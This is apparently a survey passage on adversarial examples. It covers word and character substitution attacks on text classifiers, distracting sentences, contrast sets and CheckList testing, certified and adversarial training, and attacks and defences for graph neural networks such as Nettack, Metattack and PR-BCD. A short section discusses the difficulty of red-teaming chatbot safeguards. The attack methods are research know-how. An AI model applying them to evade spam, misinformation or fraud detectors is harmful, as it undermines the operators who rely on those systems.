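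*TextAttack* (2020), a software library with 16 published attacks, splits each into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search method. The constraints matter most when interpreting the results. In the studies described earlier, people often disagreed with the original labels of altered texts. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues concluded that 96 to 99 per cent of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. TextFooler's figures are therefore better evidence that BERT's answers are easy to change than that BERT is wrong about rewordings that keep the meaning.

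### Using the gradient to choose letters

An attacker with the model's weights can still use the gradient to predict which swap will do the most harm. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for models that read text letter by letter. Such a model represents each position in the text as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character *a* with character *b* changes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss J is

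∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

If the gradient is 0.3 for "d" and 1.1 for "P", changing "d" to "P" should raise the loss by about 0.8. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single swaps, and one forward and one backward pass through the network can estimate the effects of them all. The estimates are rough because going from 0 to 1 is a large step. HotFlip therefore makes the most promising swaps, recomputes the gradient and continues from the ten best versions.

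In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made a classifier file a news story about the South African township of Soweto under science and technology instead of world news. When allowed to change up to 10 per cent of the characters, the attack made the classifier give wrong answers with at least 90 per cent confidence for more than nine in ten of the stories. A reader recognises a misspelled word from its context, but this model builds a word's vector from its letters, so one wrong letter can make the vector resemble that of a different word. After "local" became "loral", the nearest word in the model's vocabulary was "moral".

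The method also works for whole words, but Ebrahimi and colleagues had to rule out changes such as "good" to "bad". They required each replacement to have a similar vector to the original word and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they could make the classifier fail on only 41 reviews, or 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly. TextFooler's success rates are much higher because it has looser rules and allows more swaps, and also because it was tested on different models and data.

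### Training against substitutions

Adversarial training is especially expensive when the attack is a search over words. HotFlip is fast enough if it makes all its swaps after a single gradient computation. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared it with other ways of training the news classifier:

| Training examples added | Error on unaltered news (%) | Success rate of the full attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
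| None | 8.27 | 98.16 |
| Random character changes | 8.60 | 95.63 |
| Gradient-based changes to the character vectors | 8.03 | 87.43 |
| Character swaps chosen by HotFlip | 7.65 | 69.32 |

Training on real swaps worked better than training on changed vectors, which don't correspond to any actual text. It also made the classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary news. But more than two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded, mainly because the attack used for testing searched more thoroughly than the one used for training. Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks had the same weakness.

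Jin and colleagues got a smaller gain with TextFooler. They added altered texts that had fooled BERT to its training data and retrained it. Accuracy under attack on the short film reviews rose from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent. They generated these texts only once, against the original model, so the retrained model never trained on attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. Hauser and colleagues reduced the success rates of leading attacks to below 5 per cent by adding similar data during training and processing the inputs afterwards.

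### Certificates for synonym swaps

A certificate has to cover every combination of allowed swaps. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the IMDB reviews had a median of 10³¹ combinations. Limiting how many words may change, as *SAFER* (2020) does, doesn't make checking every combination feasible. A 200-word review with eight substitutes for each word still has about 2 × 10²⁵ versions with exactly ten changed words.

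If a model treats synonyms such as "film" and "movie" as one word, swapping them can't change its output. But synonyms form chains, and merging every chain in a vocabulary of 50,000 words would have put 19,122 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues instead used *interval bound propagation*, a method from work on images. It replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose that a model represents each word by one number, with these invented values for the two adjectives in the earlier review:

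- "charming" 0.9, "delightful" 1.0, "endearing" 0.5, which gives a range from 0.5 to 1.0;
- "clever" 0.8, "smart" 0.6, "ingenious" 0.3, which gives a range from 0.3 to 0.8.

If the model's score is 2 × (first number) + (second number) − 1 and a review is positive when the score is above zero, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.3. This shows that all nine versions are positive without checking each one. To find the lowest possible result of a weighted sum, the program uses the bottom of the range for each number with a positive weight and the top for each number with a negative weight. A real network repeats this calculation layer by layer.

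The ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, if two parts of the network both pass on the first number and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the method treats the two values as unrelated and gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so a robust model may get no certificate.

Jia and colleagues addressed this by training the model to have narrow ranges. They minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the ranges allow, and they let the model adjust its word vectors so that synonyms formed compact groups. Without that adjustment, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2 per cent. The table gives accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy, which is a lower limit. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence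 follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Training | IMDB, attacked (%) | IMDB, certified (%) | SNLI, attacked (%) | SNLI, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The two limits on robust accuracy are close together for the models trained with interval bounds. For the IMDB model trained on random substitutions, robust accuracy could be between 0.3 and 35.2 per cent. Training with interval bounds took two to four times as long and lowered clean accuracy from 89 to 81 per cent on IMDB and from 83 to 79 per cent on SNLI. After training, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) also reported that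 models trained this way did best when the researchers checked every allowed combination of substitutions.

The certificate covers only swaps from the chosen synonym lists, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who inserts or deletes a word. All the certified models were also much smaller and simpler than BERT. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applied the method to seven kinds of model, including the newer Mamba design, to test whether certified training carries over to texts of unlimited length. It still used IMDB reviews and synonym swaps, and it described its figures as measurements of what the certificates cover, without claiming a better way to train.

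### Four uses of adversarial text

Nobody gains much by making a program misjudge praise for a film, yet many of these papers present their attacks as security research. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, trace the confusion to four uses of adversarial text that researchers tend to mix:

- **Security**: showing how a deployed system could fail against someone who wants it to fail.
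- **Evaluation**: testing how a model copes with the varied ways in which people write.
- **Explanation**: finding out what a model's decision depends on.
- **Data augmentation**: adding altered texts to the training data to make a model more accurate or more robust.

The altered film review could serve as a test, an explanation or training data. As a test, it is fair only if the correct label is still "positive". As an explanation, the finished sentence is less useful than the deletions in the first step, which show that the model relied on two adjectives. As training data, it is useful if a model trained on it does better, and Chen and colleagues say that small changes and good writing matter most for this use.

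In security, the main priorities are that the altered text gets past the filter and keeps its harmful meaning, within a limited number of tries. Looking natural matters less, although a fake news story does need to read well. Real attackers usually learn only whether the filter blocked their text, not its confidence score.

Chen and colleagues assembled datasets for five tasks that are closer to security, such as detecting spam and misinformation. TextFooler had fooled models on film reviews nearly every time, but its success rate on these tasks was between 0.2 and 23.9 per cent, with the lowest figure for spam. Success on film reviews is therefore a poor guide to success against a spam filter. The detectors were still not secure, because some other published attacks did far better on some of the tasks.

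### Distracting sentences

Adversarial examples can test whether a model that does well on a standard test has the ability the test is meant to measure. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, examined this for SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. Models get an F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. The best model scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, but Jia and Liang suspected that models were mostly looking for a phrase of the right type near words from the question.

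To test this, they added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question without answering it. One question was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" Their program replaced names and adjectives, changing "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then picked a false answer, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. In the main test, a program tried up to five such sentences on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

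The average score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the program could add any ten words, grammatical or not, and adjust them using the model's confidence, the average for four models fell to 6.7.

People's scores also fell in the main test, from 92.6 to 79.5, but most of this drop comes from keeping only the worst of up to five results. If each group of readers has a random 7 per cent chance of getting a question wrong, the chance that at least one of five groups gets it wrong is 30 per cent. With a single distracting sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the best of the 16 models scored 56.0.

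The reading models made these errors because they were *overstable*, in Jia and Liang's term, and responded to a sentence about NBC as though it were about ABC. Most errors on altered images occur instead because the classifier is *oversensitive* to a change that doesn't matter.

Training on the distracting sentences helps only if they vary. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that models can learn to ignore the distractors, so it varied their position and the false answers. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), training against small changes to word vectors did little to counter distractors specifically. It raised scores on distracting passages mostly because it raised scores in general.

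### Small edits that change the answer

Jia and Liang kept the correct answer the same, but in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took examples from ten test sets and made small edits that usually changed the answer. For example, they changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked", which reverses the order of two events. A model that gives the same answer to both versions is over-robust in the sense defined earlier.

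An original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model passes only if it gets every version right. Gardner and colleagues define a model's *consistency* as the share of sets it passes. Consistency is much stricter than accuracy. Suppose each set has two versions with opposite answers, and a model ignores the word that differs. It gives both versions the same answer, so it gets half of the examples right but has a consistency of zero.

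| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Order of events (MATRES) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching phrases in a sentence (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last task is to decide which part of a sentence a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. If the model's errors on the two versions were independent, it would get both right about 30 per cent of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It did so only 17.3 per cent of the time, which supports Gardner and colleagues' reading that the model almost always made the same choice for the same few words, whatever followed.

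The researchers also took four of the tests themselves, each answering examples that somebody else had edited. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions, so the edits had not simply made the questions confusing. Since they were experts in these tasks, the comparison probably favours people. Gardner and colleagues also warn that, although a low consistency score proves something is wrong, a model may score high only because the experts missed the edits that would have caused errors.

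### Testing one ability at a time

A low score on a contrast set doesn't explain which ability is missing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write many small tests for separate functions. Their method, CheckList, has users list abilities such as handling negation or names and then write up to three kinds of test for each:

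- simple sentences with a known answer, such as "The food is not poor";
- changes that should make no difference, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint to an airline;
- changes that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet, which shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

The last two kinds need no labelled data, because they only compare two answers from the same model. Templates make the tests easy to produce. For example, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" yields hundreds of sentences from a few short word lists.

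Ribeiro and colleagues tested paid sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed all the tests and Google's failed 90.4 per cent. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, failed 7.2 per cent. Changing a place name changed the output of Google's service in 20.8 per cent of cases. On the task of identifying whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT was 91.1 per cent accurate on the standard test, but it failed 98 per cent of the tests with pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?"

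These rates depend heavily on the templates. A failure rate of 100 per cent on one sentence pattern shows that the model can't handle that pattern, but not how often customers write such sentences. Some tests are also a poor fit for some models. BERT and RoBERTa failed most tests with neutral statements such as "The company is Australian", but they had been trained for sentiment only on positive and negative examples. CheckList is more convincing as a way to find faults. In one experiment, people who used it wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

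### Questions written to defeat a model

Another way to find a model's faults is to have people try to fool it while it is running. Yixin Nie and colleagues used this method in 2019 to build Adversarial NLI, a dataset for the same task as SNLI. A writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a sentence for which that label was correct but the model chose another. When the model got it wrong, other people checked the label. The project ran for three rounds, and after each of the first two, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, to be the next target. Dynabench, a website launched in 2020, extended the procedure to tasks such as answering questions and judging sentiment.

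Gardner and colleagues did not use models in their procedure because a test built around one model's failures may measure that model's peculiarities instead of the ability it is meant to test. Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of questions right and make their errors independently. If a test keeps only the questions that the first model got wrong, the first scores zero and the second still scores 80 per cent, although they are equally good. If both models make exactly the same errors, both score zero. The second model's score therefore depends on how much its errors overlap with the first model's.

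The transfer results for TextFooler show how large the distortion can be. Jin and colleagues tested BERT on IMDB reviews that they had altered until a convolutional network misclassified them. BERT got 90.2 per cent right, almost the same as its ordinary accuracy. A test made of these reviews would have ranked BERT far above the convolutional network, although the network's ordinary accuracy was only about two points lower than BERT's. The models' errors overlapped more on SNLI, where BERT got 67.7 per cent right on examples that had fooled another model.

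Some failures are general, and researchers can identify them by testing models that were not used to build the test. Jia and Liang developed their distracting sentences while looking at four models and ran twelve others only afterwards. With a single random distractor, the average score fell by 32 points for the four and by 28 points for the twelve. Selection had little influence here because almost all the models shared the weakness. Changing the target model between rounds, as Adversarial NLI did, also reduces the chance that the whole test depends on one model's quirks. Even so, researchers should not compare a model used to select the questions with one that was not.

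Such tests also become outdated quickly. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes how BERT's success on an earlier set of tests led researchers to build harder ones with the help of models. One of these was HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text and includes wrong answers designed to fool machines. In 2019 people scored over 95 per cent on it and the best models under 48. GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent in 2023. Adversarial NLI is still used for small models, and *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes the benchmark's second round among its tests. The failure rates in this section all come from models from 2020 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what the leading models of 2026 get wrong.

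### When there is no correct label

All these tests have a correct answer, and most of them limit what may change. Rando and colleagues argue that research on the safety of general-purpose language models has lost both the correct answers and the limits. Changing a picture too much can change its correct label, so researchers had to limit the changes. But a chatbot's forbidden answers stay forbidden whatever the user types, so there is no natural limit on how much the input may change.

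Success is just as hard to measure when "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the output, and Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence that filters outputs with a program similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by this measure, much as a classifier that always gives the same label is perfectly robust. Measuring usefulness as well would expose such a model, but a chatbot has no single task that usefulness could be measured on.

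Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that the new problem is easier, because a model that must never explain how to build a bomb doesn't have to recognise when explaining it is appropriate. They answer that the same knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define what the model must never explain, and harder to test whether it complies. Another view is that researchers have finally moved from artificial problems to real ones, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of the small-change rule.

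The claim that adversarial problems used to be well defined is truer of images than of text. As early as 2020, Morris and colleagues complained that attacks on language models had no shared definition of success. Of the changes they examined, 38 per cent introduced grammatical errors. Text classifiers did at least have a label that people could check.

Rando and colleagues want papers to state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. For the first aim, they accept a loose definition of harm if the danger is clear. For the second, they recommend narrow problems with exact rules, and mention limiting how much an attacker can change a sentence as one possibility. Synonym lists already provide such a rule for classifiers. Applying such a rule to a chatbot would make defences easier to compare but would leave out most of what a real user can type.

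## Graph neural networks: attacks by adding and removing edges

An attacker who swaps synonyms has a short list of options for each word. An attacker who changes a graph can only add or remove edges, but has far more places to do it. A citation graph of 2,810 papers has 3.9 million pairs of papers, and the attacker could change whether any pair is connected. Most research on these attacks concerns *node classification*, in which a model is given one large graph with a few nodes correctly labelled and has to label the rest. For example, it might sort papers by topic or separate honest accounts from fraudulent ones.

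### How one added edge changes a label

Graph neural networks (GNNs) work by *message passing*. In each round, every node updates its numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours. All nodes use the same rule, and the order of the neighbours doesn't matter. After k rounds, a node has received information from nodes up to k steps away, as Bahi (2026) explains in the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*.

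Suppose that each paper has a number between −1 (its words suggest physics) and 1 (biology). In each round, a paper's number becomes the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. The model runs two rounds and classifies a paper as biology if its final number is positive. Paper T starts at 0.1 and has two neighbours, A at 0.6 and B at 0.2, whose only neighbour is T.

- **Original graph.** After the first round, T is at (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.3, A is at 0.35 and B is at 0.15. After the second, T is at 0.27, so the model answers "biology".
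- **One edge added at T.** The attacker links T to C, a physics paper at −1 whose only other neighbour is also at −1. The first round takes T to −0.025 and C to −0.63. The second takes T to −0.04, and the model answers "physics".
- **One edge added elsewhere.** The attacker links A to C instead. A drops to −0.1 in the first round, which pulls T down to 0.12 in the second. The label stays the same, but T has lost more than half of its score without any change to its own edges.

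Having many neighbours protects a node. If T had 20 neighbours and a first-round average of 0.3, the attacker would have to add edges to seven papers at −1 to make that average negative.

The graph convolutional network (GCN), the usual target in this research, replaces the plain average with

new H = σ(Â H W)

H has one row of numbers per node, W contains the learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. Â sets how much one node contributes to another. For two linked nodes u and v, the contribution is 1/√(d_u · d_v), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one.

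### What is different from images

An attacker can change how a GNN classifies one node in a graph by altering a different node, whereas altering one photograph doesn't affect how a trained classifier labels another. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of such attacks on GNNs, therefore distinguishes the *target*, which the attacker wants misclassified, from the *attacker nodes*, which the attacker controls. For example, a fraudster might hijack a few accounts to change how a model classifies an account he can't access.

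Edges, like words, are discrete, so a citation is either present or absent. Trying every combination of changes is infeasible, since in a graph of 2,810 papers there are about 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five pairs and add or remove the edge between each.

The third difference is that test nodes are usually part of the graph during training, with only their labels hidden. If an attacker alters a test node's edges and the operator then retrains the model, the attack has also altered the training data. Whether the attack counts as evasion or poisoning therefore depends on whether the operator retrains, whereas altering a photograph shown to a trained classifier is clearly evasion.

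### Nettack: one target at a time

The attack that Zügner and colleagues designed, Nettack, picks its changes on a simplified model and relies on transfer to the real one:

1. Train a GCN without the nonlinear step. Its class scores are Â²XW, where X holds the nodes' features.
2. List all permitted changes to the edges and features of the attacker nodes.
3. For each change, calculate exactly how it alters the gap between the target's score for the correct class and its highest score for a wrong one.
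4. Make the most harmful change, and return to step 2 until the budget is used up.

The exact calculation is fast because only nodes within two steps affect the target. It also works better than a gradient, which often had the wrong sign when Zügner and colleagues compared it with the true effect of changing an edge.

Nettack makes only changes that keep the overall distribution of neighbour counts almost the same. It also adds a word to a paper only if the word tends to occur with words already there. Without this second rule, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks.

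Zügner and colleagues let Nettack make two more changes than the target had neighbours, and then retrained the GCN. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation graphs, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN still classified correctly:

| Attack | Cora-ML (%) | Citeseer (%) | PolBlogs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Random edges from the target to other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |
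| Nettack, changing only five of the target's neighbours | 67 | 62 | 86 |
| Nettack, changing the target itself | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The direct attack succeeds almost every time, but a budget this large often changed the correct answer in Gosch and colleagues' artificial graphs, so the model's new label may sometimes be reasonable. The indirect attack is much weaker, as in the example with paper A.

Nettack can work with only part of the graph. A direct attack still did considerable damage with access to only the tenth of the graph closest to the target, while the indirect attack needed about three-quarters of the graph.

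### Poisoning the whole graph

Zügner and Günnemann (2019) set out to lower a model's accuracy on all nodes at once in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. Their attack, now known as Metattack, has to predict what the model will learn from the altered graph. With G′ for that graph and θ for the model's weights, the problem is

choose G′ to maximise L_attack(θ*, G′), where θ* minimises L_train(θ, G′)

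This is difficult because every change to G′ also changes the best weights θ*. Each training step computes new weights from the old weights and the graph, so Metattack can backpropagate through all the steps (100 in these experiments) to the graph. The resulting *meta-gradient* estimates how adding or removing each possible edge would change the loss *after training*. Metattack makes the edge change with the largest estimated effect, retrains its own model from scratch and repeats. It doesn't have the labels of the test nodes, so it uses its own model's predictions.

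With 5 per cent of the edges changed, a GCN's error rose from 16.6 to 24.5 per cent on Cora-ML and from 28.5 to 34.6 per cent on Citeseer. The Citeseer result was worse than that of a simple model that uses the words but not the citations. For comparison, Zügner and Günnemann tested random changes that removed edges within classes and added edges between them. These raised the error on Cora-ML only to 18.0 per cent, although the program making them used all the correct labels.

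Most of the damage happens in training. In one test the attack changed 25 per cent of the edges. A GCN trained on the original graph was 85 per cent accurate on that graph and 83 per cent accurate on the altered one. A GCN trained on the altered graph was only 52 per cent accurate, even on the original graph. An operator who suspects this kind of poisoning therefore has to retrain the model as well as restore the edges.

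About 71 per cent of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML added an edge between papers of different classes, and many defences look for such edges. But random changes followed the same pattern and did little harm, so the pattern can't fully explain the damage. Zügner and Günnemann did not establish what makes the chosen edges so damaging.

### Attacking graphs with millions of nodes

An attack that stores a number for every pair of nodes quickly runs out of memory. At 19,717 nodes it needs around 20 gigabytes, and the requirement grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) removed this obstacle in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* with *projected randomised block coordinate descent* (PR-BCD), which looks at only a small random sample of pairs at a time:

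1. Draw a random block of node pairs and give each a probability of being changed, starting at zero.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, and raise or lower the probabilities accordingly.
3. Adjust the probabilities so that the expected number of changes stays within the budget.
4. Keep the promising pairs, replace the others with new random ones and return to step 2.
5. After many rounds, draw actual changes according to the probabilities.

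The last step turns the probabilities back into edges that are either present or absent. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which builds on the method, describes sampling several altered graphs and keeping the most harmful one.

Geisler and colleagues also found that the usual loss wastes much of the budget when an attack targets all nodes together. That loss keeps rising as a misclassified node's prediction gets worse, so the attack keeps changing edges to affect nodes that are already misclassified. A loss that concentrates on nodes near the boundary between classes could double the attack's strength.

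On a graph with 2.4 million nodes, changing about 2 per cent of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60 per cent, which is no better than the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph. Attacks on single nodes worked on a graph with 111 million nodes. A greedy version of PR-BCD seems to measure real errors fairly well, since it had the smallest share of over-robustness among the attacks that Gosch and colleagues compared on artificial graphs.

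### Defences that clean or reweight edges

If harmful edges mostly join dissimilar nodes, a defence can discount edges of that kind. Before training, the simplest version, Jaccard-GCN, deletes every edge between nodes that share too few features. In the example, deleting edges between papers whose numbers differ by more than 0.6 would remove the link from T to C and keep the links to A and B.

*GNNGuard* (2020) measures how similar linked nodes are in each round of message passing. It gives dissimilar neighbours less weight or none, and carries some of that weighting over to the next round.

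*Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) presents Pro-GNN, a method that learns a new graph. It alternates between improving the GNN and improving the graph. The new graph should stay close to the original, have few edges, link nodes with similar features and have *low rank*, which roughly means that a few broad patterns account for most of its edges.

Geisler and colleagues' Soft Median keeps the edges but changes how a node combines its neighbours. Neighbours far from the median count for less, so a few extreme ones can't dominate. In the example, adding C takes T's first-round average to −0.025, but the median of the four numbers is 0.15. In a test on the graph with 111 million nodes, the attacker could change a quarter as many edges as the target had. The attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time against an ordinary model and 30 per cent against one with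 the Soft Median.

### Adversarial training and certificates

In principle, adversarial training works for graphs as it does for images, with a search for harmful edge changes replacing PGD. Geisler and colleagues thought PR-BCD was well suited to this search but left adversarial training for later because of the extra computing time. When the test nodes are present during training, a model can look perfectly robust by memorising its answer for each node, since it will repeat that answer however an attacker rewires the graph. Such a model has learned nothing it could use on a new node.

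Randomised smoothing needs a different kind of noise, because nobody can add a small Gaussian amount to an edge. In a simple version, the noise deletes each edge with a probability of 0.9, and the classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the graph. Suppose that the model answers "biology" for 99 per cent of the noisy copies of the original graph, and an attacker adds r edges. With probability 0.9^r, the noise deletes all the added edges, and what remains is distributed exactly like a noisy copy of the original. The share of "biology" answers is then at least

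0.99 × 0.9^r

This is 0.526 for six added edges and 0.474 for seven, so the certificate covers up to six. A similar argument covers up to 37 removed edges if the attacker adds none.

The drawback is that the model receives few of the graph's edges. A paper with four citations loses all of them in 66 per cent of the noisy copies, so the vote depends mostly on the paper's words. Geisler and colleagues warn that even *sparse smoothing*, a version designed for graphs with few edges, may be too slow for very large graphs because it runs the model many times.

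### Testing the defences with adaptive attacks

Nearly all of these defences first looked effective because researchers had tested them with attacks made for an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) repeated for graphs what Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues had done for images. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, they sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited in each category. The seven included Jaccard-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and the Soft Median. They tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

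An attacker who knows that a defence deletes edges between dissimilar nodes can search among the edges it will keep. In the example, the attacker looks for a paper E that leans mildly towards physics, at −0.4, but has four neighbours at −1. T and E differ by 0.5, so the filter keeps the new edge between them. In the first round, E's neighbours lower its value to −0.72. In the second, E lowers T's value to −0.02, and the model classifies T as physics. The filter makes the attacker's search harder, but adding one edge can still change the classification.

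Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to get a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN. SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation, took three days because the approximation makes the gradients unstable. The team used a smoother step in place of the approximation while searching for edges to change, then restored the approximation for the final test. Changing 2 per cent of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24 per cent. Attacking Pro-GNN required a combination of several tricks.

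The models were compared across attack budgets by how far their accuracy stayed above that of a model that ignores the graph. Adaptive attacks lowered this kind of score by 40 per cent on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. The Soft Median and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their inventors reported.

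Models with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust, unlike in the image experiments. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that better defences might still reveal a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their evidence comes mainly from two small citation graphs. It also doesn't cover adversarial training, a category in which they placed ten of the 49 defences but tested none.

Some new defences are still published with weaker tests. *KCES* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes deleting the edges that most affect an estimate of the model's test error. In its experiments, standard attacks such as Nettack and Metattack alter the graph before the defence cleans it, so the results are weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who plans for the cleaning.

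### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments for *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, with seven attacks on six graphs. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model. One of the seven attacks is a simple baseline that picks edges by the nodes' features and numbers of neighbours, without any gradients. The table gives the share of target nodes that a finished model misclassified after a single edge change:

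| Attack | Cora, GCN (%) | Citeseer, GCN (%) | PubMed, GCN (%) | Cora, GNNGuard (%) | Citeseer, GNNGuard (%) | PubMed, GNNGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 13.20 | 15.20 | 10.93 | 6.27 | 4.67 | 6.53 |
| Nettack | 29.60 | 28.13 | 33.73 | 6.80 | 4.67 | 2.93 |
| PR-BCD | 32.13 | 34.53 | 29.60 | 8.13 | 3.07 | 4.27 |

PR-BCD's edge changes were selected using a GCN, and its lead on Cora and Citeseer depends partly on the attacked model also being a GCN. In evasion attacks on three other kinds of GNN, it no longer beat a simpler gradient attack.

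The choice of target nodes also had a large effect. Many earlier papers copied Nettack's selection of the ten nodes that the model classifies most confidently, ten that it barely gets right and twenty at random, which includes few nodes with many neighbours. Ngo and colleagues added the ten nodes with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest. The attacks caused errors on only 5 to 28 per cent of the best-connected nodes, even without a defence. Tuning the attacked model also changed one attack's success rate against one kind of GNN by an average of 15 percentage points. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer but sometimes harder on PubMed.

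Differences in experimental setup may explain why two studies disagree about which of two attacks, SGA or PR-BCD, is stronger. On a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, Ngo and colleagues found that SGA caused errors on 36.67 per cent of targets with one edge change, compared with 23.33 per cent for PR-BCD. Geisler and colleagues had found PR-BCD far ahead on the same graph, at 92 per cent against 58 per cent for SGA. But they ran PR-BCD directly on the attacked model and allowed more edge changes for targets with more neighbours.

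The low figures for GNNGuard don't show that it would resist an attacker who knows how it works. Ngo and colleagues say their study does not cover attacks designed around each defence's mechanism. They did run PR-BCD directly against defended models, which made little difference, but this is a standard attack without the adjustments that Mujkanovic and colleagues found necessary. The table also gives reason for doubt, because the simple baseline did at least as well as Nettack against GNNGuard on Citeseer, and better than both optimised attacks on PubMed. An attack that loses its whole advantage over such a crude method is probably targeting edges that the defence deletes.

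In Chameleon, a graph where linked nodes often belong to different classes, GNNGuard deleted every edge, and no attack then caused a single error.

### Who could rewrite the edges?

Most of these experiments let the attacker add or remove any edge in the graph, or any edge attached to the target. In real graphs, there are limits on which edges an attacker can change, and these limits differ from graph to graph.

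In a **citation graph**, authors choose their own references, but they can't edit other people's or easily change a published list. They can write a new paper that cites the target, which adds a node as well as an edge. An attacker would have little obvious reason to get a paper classified under the wrong topic. Researchers often use citation graphs because they are public and labelled, so results on them are better read as worst-case tests than as forecasts of attacks.

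**Social networks** are a better fit for these attacks. Zügner and colleagues mention fake friendships and hijacked accounts, and both occur in practice. Someone with a few accounts can add or delete those accounts' links, but can't delete a friendship between two strangers. The closest experiment is Nettack's indirect attack through five neighbours, which left the GCN correct on 67 per cent of targets in Cora-ML. Links between blogs are easier still to add, since bloggers can link to whomever they like.

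In a financial graph, an edge may be a payment. A fraudster can add edges by sending money to respectable accounts, but can't erase a payment from the bank's records. Geisler and colleagues describe an earlier attack on such a graph that worked by deleting a single edge. A fraudster could avoid that edge only by planning ahead and sending the money by another route. A realistic attack budget would include money and time, and would treat additions and deletions separately.

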